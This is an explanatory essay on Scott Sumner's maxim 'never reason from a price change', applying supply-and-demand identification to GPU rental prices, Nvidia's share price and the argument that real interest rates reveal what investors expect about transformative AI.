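# "Never reason from a price change": reading market signals about AI

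## What a price change shows, and what else to check

"Never reason from a price change" is a maxim of the American economist Scott Sumner. It warns against drawing conclusions from a rise or fall in price without asking what caused it. A price can rise because buyers want more of something or because sellers offer less of it, and the two causes have very different implications. The maxim grew out of teaching and arguments about central banks, but it applies wherever people treat a market as a source of information. Writers on artificial intelligence often look for information in the rental price of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), the share prices of chip companies, and interest rates.

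The best-known statement of the rule is *Never reason from a price change*, which Sumner posted on his blog, The Money Illusion, in May 2010. It opens with the example of petrol. The world used more oil when the price hit $147 a barrel than it did a year later at about half that price, although many of his students expected people to buy less petrol when the price is high. Strong demand had pushed the price up, and then weak demand pulled it down, so price and consumption moved together. They moved in opposite directions in the 1974 oil shock, when supply fell, the price rose and people used less, as Sumner (2020) points out in *A Critique of Interest Rate–Oriented Monetary Economics*.

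Sumner had named the error ten months earlier. In The Money Illusion's *Why is supply and demand so confusing?* (July 2009), he complained about "reasoning from a price change". He used to give advanced students a survey in which 100 people go to the cinema when a ticket costs $6 and 300 go when it costs $9, and ask whether this violates the laws of supply and demand. Very few saw that it doesn't, because more people want to go in the evening, so cinemas charge more and sell more seats. The next day, in *Did confusion over S&D cause the crash of 2008?*, he used the example of copper, which cost $2.85 a pound in 2006 and reached $4.30 in 2007, when consumers bought 26% more of it. Sumner bet that many students would find this inconsistent with theory, but that far fewer would object if the same fact were phrased as "producers sold 26% more".

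By 2010 Sumner was criticizing professional economists for reasoning from price changes. Tim Duy and Paul Krugman had suggested that the euro crisis of that spring might help the American recovery in the short run. The United States exported little to the euro zone, and the crisis had lowered oil prices and long-term interest rates, which is good for people who buy oil or borrow. Sumner granted that cheaper oil and credit help if nothing else changes, but he thought both had become cheaper because the crisis had lowered expected growth in total spending, in America and elsewhere. Oil prices and interest rates had also fallen sharply in late 2008, when their fall was no reason for optimism.

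His advice was to "always start one step earlier", with the cause of the price change. If oil is cheap because Saudi Arabia is pumping more, that is good news for the American economy. If Europeans are buying less oil, the effect on America might still be good. If a worldwide rush to hold dollars is cutting spending, cheap oil is a symptom of something bad.

### A worked example

Here is an invented market. At a price of P dollars, buyers want 60 − 10P units and sellers offer 20 + 10P. The equilibrium price is the one at which those amounts are equal, which here is $2, with 40 units sold. Economists speak of a demand shift when buyers want more or less at every given price, and of a supply shift when sellers offer more or less at every given price. (Someone who buys less only because the price went up has not shifted demand.) Now suppose the price goes to $3. Several different shifts would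 do that:

| What changed | New equilibrium | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want 20 more at every price | 80 − 10P = 20 + 10P | $3 | 50 |
| Sellers offer 20 fewer at every price | 60 − 10P = 10P | $3 | 30 |
| Buyers want 10 more, sellers offer 10 fewer | 70 − 10P = 10 + 10P | $3 | 40 |

Someone who sees only the price needs the quantity to tell a boom from a shortage. The quantity alone isn't enough either. Sales rise from 40 to 50 whether demand or supply rises by 20, but the price drops to $1 if it was supply. Sumner extended the warning to quantities in the title of a later post on The Money Illusion, *Stop reasoning from a price (or quantity) change* (2019).

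The identification problem is the difficulty of telling which of several possible causes produced a change. Every observed price and quantity is a point where the supply and demand curves cross, and both curves may have moved since the last observation. The Incidental Economist's *Supply, Demand, and the Endogeneity of Prices* connects the maxim to an early remedy, which the economist Philip Wright applied to flaxseed in 1928. Wright looked for "curve shifters", which are factors that affect only supply or only demand. The price of cottonseed, a substitute, changes how much flaxseed people want but not what it costs to grow. Supply shifts with the yield per acre, which depends mostly on the weather and doesn't affect demand.

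Without a shifter of that kind, price and quantity show how supply and demand have shifted only if the slopes of the curves are known. Conversable Economist's *Supply and Demand* (2020) explains that the shape of the supply curve matters a great deal because a change in demand moves the market along it. Suppose the invented market moves to $3 and 45 units. Given the supply curve above, demand has risen by 15 and supply has fallen by 5. But if sellers respond more strongly to price and really offer −20 + 30P, which also comes to 40 units at $2, the same price and quantity imply that supply has fallen by 25, while demand has still risen by 15.

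If demand curves slope down and supply curves slope up, a price and a quantity that rise together still mean that demand rose, whatever supply did. Sumner went a bit further in 2015, when a reader of Econlib, an economics site where he blogged, asked what economists do if both curves move at once. He answered that they look at the change in quantity, which suggests which shift was larger. That's fine as a rule of thumb, but it fails in the example just given, where the quantity rose even though the supply shift was larger.

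### Where "never" is too strong

The economist Nick Rowe raised what he called picky exceptions in the comments under the 2010 post. A firm that sets its own price can sensibly ask what a higher price would do to its profits. A government that controls rents can ask what would happen if it lowered the legal rent. An economist can imagine a price away from equilibrium to see whether the market would bring it back. Sumner agreed and said he should have written "never reason from an equilibrium market price change".

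He allows another exception when everyone knows why the price changed. If everyone in a conversation knows that the government has just put a large new tax on cigarettes, it is fine to say that higher cigarette prices will reduce smoking. This exception covers a good deal of ordinary speech, and one reader of Econlib's *Don't confuse supply with quantity supplied* (2023) disliked the slogan because the context sometimes makes clear which curve moved.

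The economist Steven Landsburg had a different complaint in 2009. Sumner had mocked a textbook for telling students that they will buy more frozen yogurt if its price falls, but Landsburg thought the textbook was right. If a health scare puts people off yogurt, they buy less, but the scare also lowers the price, which leads them to buy somewhat more than they otherwise would. Prices do affect what each buyer does, but an observer can't infer the total amount sold from the lower price alone, because the total also depends on the scare.

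David Glasner endorsed the maxim in Uneasy Money's *Never Mistake a Change in Quantity Demanded for a Change in Demand* and added another possible cause of a price change. Supply and demand may both have stayed the same while the market moved into or out of equilibrium. For example, a seller may have kept the price low and made customers wait. When that seller raises the price, the increase may reflect demand that was there all along.

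Glasner also thought Sumner was overusing his own rule. A reader had asked what happens when the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) lowers interest rates, and Sumner had replied with the maxim. But the question already named a cause, the Fed's decision. Sumner responded that the Fed lowers rates by creating money, and that the new money is what affects the economy. Glasner had been assuming the new money too, so they more or less agreed. Still, a Fed decision can be too vague a cause to reason from.

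### Why someone who trusts markets can accept the maxim

Sumner still thinks people should pay attention to markets. He accepts the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that market prices already reflect the available information. He has defended it against people who predict that bubbles will burst, including the economist Tyler Cowen. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* quotes Cowen calling Bitcoin a bubble at about $30. Sumner's motto is that good economists "infer market predictions" instead of making their own.

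These views are compatible because the hypothesis is about what information goes into a price, while the maxim is about what an observer can infer from it. The price of oil may reflect everything traders know about Saudi wells and European factories, but an observer can't tell from that price alone whether a change came from supply or demand. Separating the two requires other prices, and many of the useful ones come from the bond market.

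The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future payment is marked down to its value today. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 now at a discount rate of 2%, and about $61 at 5%. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so a buyer who pays $82 for that future $100 earns 2% a year, and one who pays $61 earns 5%. Yields therefore rise when bond prices fall. Traders measure small changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield directly measures a real interest rate. The gap between the yields of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, called the TIPS spread, is a rough gauge of the inflation that investors expect.

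Shares are also claims on future payments, so a lower interest rate makes them more valuable if expected profits stay the same, but expected profits often change. In *Warning*, an essay on why the Fed can't rescue AI, Krugman recalls that the Fed's many rate cuts during the dot-com collapse produced brief rallies but did nothing to stop it.

An interest rate is also a price, the price of credit. Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate, said he could not explain why negative real interest rates had not led companies and governments to invest more. Sumner argued that rates were low mainly because few wanted to borrow, which also keeps investment low. One reader objected that American mortgage lenders had tightened their standards, which reduces the supply of credit. Both could be true, because when price and quantity fall together, demand must have fallen, but supply may have risen or fallen.

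In the euro crisis, Sumner relied on simultaneous falls in oil and other commodity prices, American share prices and TIPS spreads. Extra Saudi oil would explain the fall in oil prices but not the fall in American shares. A reader then pointed out that Sumner himself seemed to be reasoning from a price change. He had treated the dollar's rise against the euro as a sign of a rush for dollars, but traders might simply have expected the European Central Bank to create more euros. Sumner replied that oil was getting a bit cheaper even in euros, which would be unexpected if the worry were European inflation. I think the maxim is most useful when it leads to this kind of check, using a second price that should move differently under each explanation.

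Adding more prices does not always help. Another reader pointed out that gold was rising, although it had fallen in the crash of 2008, and Sumner admitted that he did not understand gold prices even in hindsight. Extra prices also don't help if they would all move the same way under every explanation. In The Money Illusion's *Evidence of Reverse Causality?*, Sumner counted seven variables that shifted strikingly after August 2008, all as one would expect if money had become very tight. He conceded that five of them would have done the same after any sharp fall in total demand. His case therefore rests on the other two, the rise in real interest rates and the steep fall of the euro, which pointed to tight money in particular.

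### A procedure for reading a price

These points add up to five steps.

1. Name the price and its market. "Interest rates" is too loose, for example. When the Fed cut its short-term rate in January 2001, long-term bond yields went up.
2. List the shifts that could have moved the price, including those that push in opposite directions. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, does this for AI: spending on data centers pushes rates up, weaker housing investment offsets it for now, and AI could yet lower inflation.
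3. Find a quantity or a second price on which those causes differ.
4. Check the timing against dated news.
5. State what remains undecided.

Timing alone can reveal a lot about why a price changed. The Money Illusion's *Archive for the Category Never Reason From a Price Change* includes a post on two Fed announcements, in January 2001 and September 2007. Both times, the Fed cut its rate by half a percentage point instead of the usual quarter, and shares jumped and long-term yields rose on the news. Because the markets reacted so abruptly, Sumner could attribute the moves to the announcements rather than to a slower change in the economy. An event study applies the same idea more systematically, by comparing how prices move right around a dated event with how they move at other times.

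In *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, published in May 2026, Sumner (2026) reported Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's earlier argument that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth soon. He mentioned that others expect an AI boom to lower interest rates, but said he did not find their models' assumptions about income distribution plausible. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner (2026) predicted that real GDP will not grow at double-digit rates. He based this on uneven productivity growth rather than a market price, since productivity can explode in a sector like software while much of the economy continues to grow slowly.

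## Reading GPU rental prices and Nvidia's share price

Companies can rent GPUs by the hour from big cloud providers such as Amazon, or from newer specialists, called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. Investors watch these rental prices for early signs that the AI boom is ending. The longest price record is for Nvidia's H100, which reached customers in late 2022. Nvidia has since added the H200 and the faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

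H100 rents fell sharply between 2023 and 2025 and then recovered a little. Eugene Cheah, whose company runs AI models for customers, described the start of the fall in *$2 H100s* (2024). An H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023, for those who could get one, and by October 2024 several resale sites sometimes offered it for under $2. *The Great GPU Shortage* covers later dates. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and arranges some rentals itself. The most recent figures come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

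| Date | H100 per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $8 | short-term, during the shortage |
| October 2024 | under $2 | cheapest resale offers |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contracts |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | completed neocloud rentals |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | "implied" rental price |

These figures don't form a single series because the rows list different kinds of prices. But the direction is clear enough to ask what caused each move.

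### Why rents fell and then rose

The fall could have come from more chips and more firms renting them out, or from weaker demand for computing. Cheah attributed it to both. Companies that had reserved too many GPUs were reselling them, which added to supply. Fewer startups were training large models from scratch, because they could adapt free ones instead, and that reduced demand.

Nvidia's filings help to separate changes in supply from changes in demand. Its data center revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $115.2 billion in the next. Chip prices did not more than double, so Nvidia must have shipped many more chips. Since rents were falling at the same time, supply must have risen, even if demand also changed. SemiAnalysis also says that before late 2025, providers had much larger stocks of GPUs and cut prices to keep them in use.

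Cheah could still be right about the startups. Nvidia's revenue includes chips that companies like Meta bought for their own use and never rented out, so total demand could grow while demand from small renters shrank. The arrival of Blackwell, a better chip, further complicates the interpretation because it reduces demand for H100s while increasing the supply of computing as a whole.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise of almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 to both demand and supply. Demand grew because of image and video generation and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, often many at a time. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. On the supply side, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their levels of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than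 their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers.

Expensive memory can't fully explain the rise in rents. Alone, it would have raised rents but reduced the number of chips in use, and that number was growing quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That count includes chips made by Google and others and covers whole years, so it only roughly matches the H100 market over the winter. But if customers paid more per chip and used more chips, demand must have risen. The memory shortage made rents rise further, and was itself partly a result of AI demand, since data centers were buying up the memory.

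### Problems with the measurements

Surveys disagree about how much rents went up. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* relays a Chinese news report that put the increase in China below 40%. That report also quotes typical rents of 50,000 to 60,000 yuan before the increase and 80,000 to 90,000 yuan after. The apparent rise of about half isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the later figure includes the cost of rack space.

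Advertised prices differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, against $2.74 in completed rentals. Reported prices for newer chips also vary widely by source. In early December, a B200 cost $8.92 an hour according to Ornn, which publishes a rental index, $8.24 according to S&P and $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), the Ukrainian article that reports these figures, notes that most of the data comes from neoclouds and that the largest cloud providers do more of their business through long contracts.

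Long contracts are much cheaper per hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data center operators earn per megawatt of capacity per year. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Some of the gap probably reflects an expectation that rents will fall, but it overstates the size of that fall. Providers also accept less for a long commitment because they can borrow cheaply against it, and the lowest figure is from a contract that Microsoft signed in November 2025, close to the bottom of the market.

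A posted price can also stay the same while demand rises sharply. Providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent without a contract, usually change their prices only when nearly all their machines are busy or too many are idle. Amazon, for example, cut its H100 price by more than 40% in one step in June 2025. SemiAnalysis considers utilization (the share of machines in use) a better indicator of demand than price in this market. In early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. During such shortages, the posted price understates demand because many people willing to pay it can't get a machine.

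Chips also differ in how much computing they do per hour. On 28 November, renting a B200 cost 3.2 times as much as renting an H100, so the B200 was cheaper for any job it finished more than 3.2 times as fast. Digital Citizen points out that better software lets the same H100 produce more per hour. Its rent can therefore go up while the cost of computing goes down.

AI companies charge for output by the token, a fragment of a word, and token prices have moved in the opposite direction from rents. According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Phillips (2026) observes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that people treat both prices as measures of AI demand. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Token use went up, so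 the lower price reflects greater supply. Someone who looked only at token prices would have concluded that interest in AI was collapsing.

### What a share price contains

GPU rents are the price of computing that someone is using now, whereas Nvidia's share price depends on all of the company's future profits. If next year's profit per share is D, profits grow at a yearly rate g, and investors discount them at a rate r, then a share is worth D ÷ (r − g).

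Suppose a company will earn 100 next year, its profits will grow by 5% a year, and the discount rate is 9%. It is worth 100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or 2,500. If its value falls to 2,000, investors may have raised the discount rate to 10%, lowered their forecast of growth to 4%, or cut their estimate of next year's profit to 80. Any one of these changes gives 2,000, so the share price alone can't show which of them happened.

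Small changes of opinion matter so much because most of the value lies far in the future. In this example, profits from the first ten years account for only 31% of the 2,500, so a fifth of the company's value can disappear without any change in what it sells today.

### DeepSeek and the fall of January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at $5.6 million. That figure assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each GPU and left out earlier research. Many people interpreted the fall in Nvidia's shares as a sign that AI would need far fewer chips than investors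 had thought.

Other prices that day support this reading. Yields on US government bonds fell, so a rise in safe interest rates can't explain the drop. Shares in Vistra, a power company that hoped to supply data centers, lost 28%, while Apple's rose about 3%. Investors seem to have decided that AI would be cheaper to build, which is bad for suppliers of chips and electricity but good for companies that use AI in their products. If they had decided that AI was less useful, Apple would have had little reason to gain.

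DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December, and R1 had been out for a week when Nvidia's shares fell. Over the weekend, it was mainly the amount of attention that had changed, as DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. This timing is hard to reconcile with the view that prices reflect public information at once. Nvidia's shares have also barely moved around most other releases of AI models.

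Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal leads people to burn more of it. Whether this holds for chips depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If an answer from an AI model takes half as much computing as before, demand for chips rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers.

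Chip sales kept growing. Nvidia's data center revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash, $41.1 billion two quarters later and $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. The prediction that Nvidia would sell fewer chips was wrong, at least over that period. This doesn't prove Nadella right, since demand might have grown just as much without DeepSeek. H100 rents were still as low as $1.70 that October, so someone who looked only at rents might have concluded that the pessimists were right.

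### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The worst day for technology shares was 5 November. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Phillips also cites the pressure on AI companies, whose computing was getting more expensive while they charged less for each token.

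Some of these worries lower expected profits and others raise the discount rate. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its existing debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. The higher yield appears to reflect a higher discount rate, but it also depends on the profits lenders expect CoreWeave to make, because they ask for more when they think a company may not repay them.

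Doubts about AI itself may have played little part. The venture investor David Cahn thinks shares crashed because investors realized that spending on data centers had become unsustainable and circular, with AI companies and their suppliers funding one another. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) argues that AI's abilities were improving faster than ever. Cahn invests in young AI companies, so he has a financial interest in optimism, but his distinction is useful. Buying shares in a chip maker is a bet on how much others will spend on chips, and that spending can fall while AI gets better.

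Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November and then got it back, amid a scandal over chips reaching China. The American government also stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This rule reduced demand for Nvidia's products and increased the supply of chips for rent, because those that Chinese companies had been renting became available to others. It could therefore lower both Nvidia's share price and GPU rents without anyone changing their mind about AI.

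For most of the sell-off, GPU rents did not fall. In mid-October, H100 rents were 4.6% higher than a month earlier. Over the three months to early December, B200 rents rose 40% on Ornn's index and 20% on SemiAnalysis's. A collapse in current AI use is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in shares.

By late November, though, parts of the rental market were weakening. Parekh reports that Ornn's index for the B300 had dropped 24% since mid-October. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, reports that rents on some long leases fell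 by 30% to 40% within weeks and that a few startups began reselling capacity they had reserved. But the decline was not general, since the H200's rent rose 14.7% and the B200's 4.7% in the week to 28 November.

More supply explains much of this weakness. The China rule freed up chips, and JPMorgan expected shipments to reach 23.3 million in 2027. Demand may also be softening. Phillips found that growth in AI spending had slowed sharply even though use had surged, and that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Nvidia now supports its own customers, so its sales are becoming harder to use as a check, and rising chip sales could partly reflect its own money. It has set aside up to $118 billion to back data center clients and has promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from neoclouds that can't find enough business.

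The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund lost heavily on AI in the summer, thinks the market has mistaken high rents for part of an ordinary commodity cycle, in which a shortage ends in a glut of new chips. He expects AI systems to speed up their own improvement and push rents to hundreds of dollars an hour. Today's rents would be high in either case, but the prices of long contracts should differ. Anyone who expected such high rents would pay a large premium to lock in GPUs for five years. Renters currently get a large discount on long contracts, which suggests that few renters agree with him, even allowing for the providers' cheaper borrowing.

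### Why shares are a poor gauge of AI timelines

Some people hope to use Nvidia's share price to predict when transformative AI (AI with an effect as large as the industrial revolution's) will arrive. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives four reasons why this is difficult.

The most important complication in reading Nvidia's share price is that the shares are worth nothing if AI causes human extinction. Suppose investors become certain that transformative AI is close, with an even chance that it doubles Nvidia's value or kills everyone. The expected value of the shares is half of twice the old price, which is the old price. The share price need not move, even though investors have completely changed their view of the future.

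Even if AI goes well, its makers may not keep the profits. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn until it restructured in 2025. A government might also seize, or try to seize, a company that had built such a powerful technology.

The winner may also be a company whose shares the public can't buy. Chow and colleagues compare this to buying shares in car makers around 1900, before Ford existed. This objection has weakened since they wrote, because Anthropic is now listed, but OpenAI was still raising money privately in December 2026.

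Finally, faster growth raises the discount rate as well as profits. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, so they want a higher return to do so. How much higher depends on how willing they are to shift spending between years, which economists measure with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. In the standard model, one extra percentage point of growth raises the discount rate by one point divided by this elasticity.

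Take the company worth 2,500 again, and suppose that expected growth in the economy and in its profits rises by a point, from 5% to 6%. If the elasticity is one half, the discount rate goes up by two points, from 9% to 11%, and the company is worth 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000. Good news about growth has produced the same fall as the bad news did earlier. If the elasticity is 2, the discount rate rises by only half a point and the value goes up to about 2,860. Shares therefore fall on news of faster growth when the elasticity is below one. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the example that follows it is correct.)

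Economists disagree about whether the true figure is above or below one. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomics papers often assume a value below one, while papers on asset prices typically assume a value above one. Best and colleagues (2020) estimated it at 0.1 from the choices of mortgage borrowers. At that value, the extra point of growth would add ten points to the discount rate and cut the company's value to about 770.

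## The argument from real interest rates to AI timelines

Good and bad outcomes from AI move Nvidia's share price in opposite directions, but both should raise long-term real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post whose title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis. They turned the post into a paper that November and revised it in June 2026.

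As with shares, the argument starts from what economists call consumption smoothing, in which people who expect to be much richer later save less now. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct soon also has no reason to save. If enough people hold either belief, fewer lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. Chow and colleagues consider an aligned case, in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and an unaligned case, in which it kills everyone. Investors who expected either case would demand higher long-term rates years in advance.

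Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly mispriced. They estimated that in the second case someone could make a trillion dollars from US government bonds alone.

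### The Ramsey rule

Behind the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the yearly growth of consumption over the same period. The Greek letter ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future, either from impatience or because they may not be alive to enjoy it, so a higher risk of extinction raises ρ. The letter σ (sigma) is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, as in the share-price example. (The forum post uses σ for the inverse of this, and so writes the last term as σg.)

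If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, which is fairly normal for a rich country. Growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2, and even with σ at 2, growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%. No real rate in the forum post's data went above 5%.

The simple rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they are unsure, and growth follows a standard bell-shaped distribution, the rule gains a third term:

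r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, which measures how widely possible outcomes spread around the average. The term lowers the rate because an extra dollar is worth more to people in a bad year than in a good one, so when the range of outcomes widens, they save more as a precaution and lenders accept a lower rate. In ordinary times the effect is tiny. If σ is 1 and growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.02 points. If AI made growth stray by 20 points, uncertainty would lower the rate by two points.

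### A one-year example

Suppose that people have logarithmic utility (σ = 1), so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Suppose they also value next year's well-being 99% as much as this year's. One plus the interest rate is then 1 divided by the product of 0.99 and the average value of an extra dollar next year relative to one today.

| What people expect next year | Average value of a dollar | Real interest rate |
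|---|---|---|
| 1% growth for certain | 0.990 | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 1% | 0.968 | 4.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 1% growth | 0.891 | 13.4% |
| 10% chance that spending falls by 30%, otherwise 1% growth | 1.034 | −2.3% |

Extinction has a much larger effect than explosive growth because a dollar still has some value to rich people. After a year of 30% growth, a dollar is worth 77% as much to them as before, whereas after extinction it is worth nothing. The second row also shows the effect of uncertainty. Average growth there is 3.9%, and the interest rate would be 4.9% if people were certain of that growth.

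The last row describes a disaster that people survive. They save more to prepare for it, which pushes the real interest rate below zero. Much of the worry about AI is about this kind of disaster, since people who expect to lose their jobs expect to live through the change but be short of money.

### From one year to thirty

A 30-year yield is roughly an average of the one-year rates that investors expect over those 30 years. Suppose they are sure rates will be 2% for 20 years, then 31% for ten once transformative AI arrives. The 30-year yield is then about 10.9%, while the 10-year yield is still 2%. If they expect AI only in the last year, the 30-year yield is 2.9%, and the increase would be easy to miss. In principle, comparing bonds of different lengths could therefore show when investors expect AI to arrive.

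Investors who only think AI might arrive affect long yields much less. The next table uses the assumptions of the one-year example and varies the chance that humanity goes extinct before the bond pays out.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

A lender who faces a 10% risk of never being repaid needs less than half a percentage point of extra interest a year over 30 years to compensate for it. Similarly, a 10% chance that 30% growth starts now and lasts for 30 years raises the 30-year rate to only 2.4%. The low rates of 2022 are therefore good evidence that few investors were confident of transformative AI, but they do little to show that investors ruled it out.

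Chow and colleagues mainly argued against confident forecasts. They put the probabilities of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was then 2040, into a standard growth model and found that it implied much higher interest rates than the market showed. They thought bond prices most clearly contradicted the idea that transformative AI would come within ten years. That fits the table, where the 10-year rate reacts about three times as strongly as the 30-year rate.

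### Do rates actually follow expected growth?

To test the link, Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries about the growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds in countries that issued them. For other countries, they subtracted the forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They also corrected for the risk that a government might not repay.

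In the November 2023 draft, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53 points. This coefficient corresponds to 1/σ in the Ramsey rule. Taken literally, the average implies that growth of 30% instead of 1% would raise real rates by about 15 points, roughly half as much as in the simple example. Rates also rise with growth in the 2026 revision. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, updated July 2026) reports that the revision links medium-term real rates to both expected growth and the growth that followed.

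Still, expected growth explained very little of why rates differed or changed. It accounted for 27% of the variation in the best-fitting of the 2023 regressions and about 1% in several others. Chow and colleagues attribute some of the weak fit to noisy data, and the fit did improve when they compared changes over five years instead of a few months. But they also say that many other things seem to move real rates.

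The estimate also comes from small changes in expected growth, so it may not hold for a jump to 30%. The main regressions leave out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next, although the sign of the result stayed the same with those cases included.

Interest rates also affect growth, which complicates the argument. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates come with low growth. Chow and colleagues use ten-year rates because prices and wages have time to adjust over a decade, and the central bank's influence on real rates fades.

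### Do people save less when they expect to die?

People should spend somewhat more now if their survival becomes less likely, because money spent today brings enjoyment for certain, while savings are useful only to someone who lives. This is true even of people who plan only for the futures in which they survive. They might keep saving for the same reason that card players who are losing badly often play as if the one card that could save them is coming, since nothing else they do will matter. But savers give up enjoyment today, and the card players make no such sacrifice.

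Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on interest rates and extinction, so they rely on studies of how individuals behave when they learn they will probably live longer or shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the real figures. In America, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

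These studies are good evidence that a shorter expected life weakens the motive to save, but they can't show how far the interest rate would move if everyone's life expectancy fell at once. The people studied also had relatives who would outlive them, so some still had a reason to leave money behind.

Chow and colleagues contradict themselves about the Cold War, which might seem a closer parallel. Their forum post says that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, while their 2023 draft says that most of the studies found they saved more. The title of one of those studies, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), fits the forum post, so the draft probably has the direction reversed, at least for that study. The study is weak evidence about extinction either way, because it used a survey of only 431 Americans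 and a nuclear war would leave survivors who needed their savings.

### When extra money stays valuable

The aligned case depends on people caring less about an extra dollar once they are rich. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new products can prevent this. A millionaire in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price. If AI leads to treatments that add decades to life, even rich people may keep saving to have as much money as possible in the future. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

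Concern for status has a similar effect. If people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, growth that made everyone richer would not make an extra dollar less valuable, so nobody would save less.

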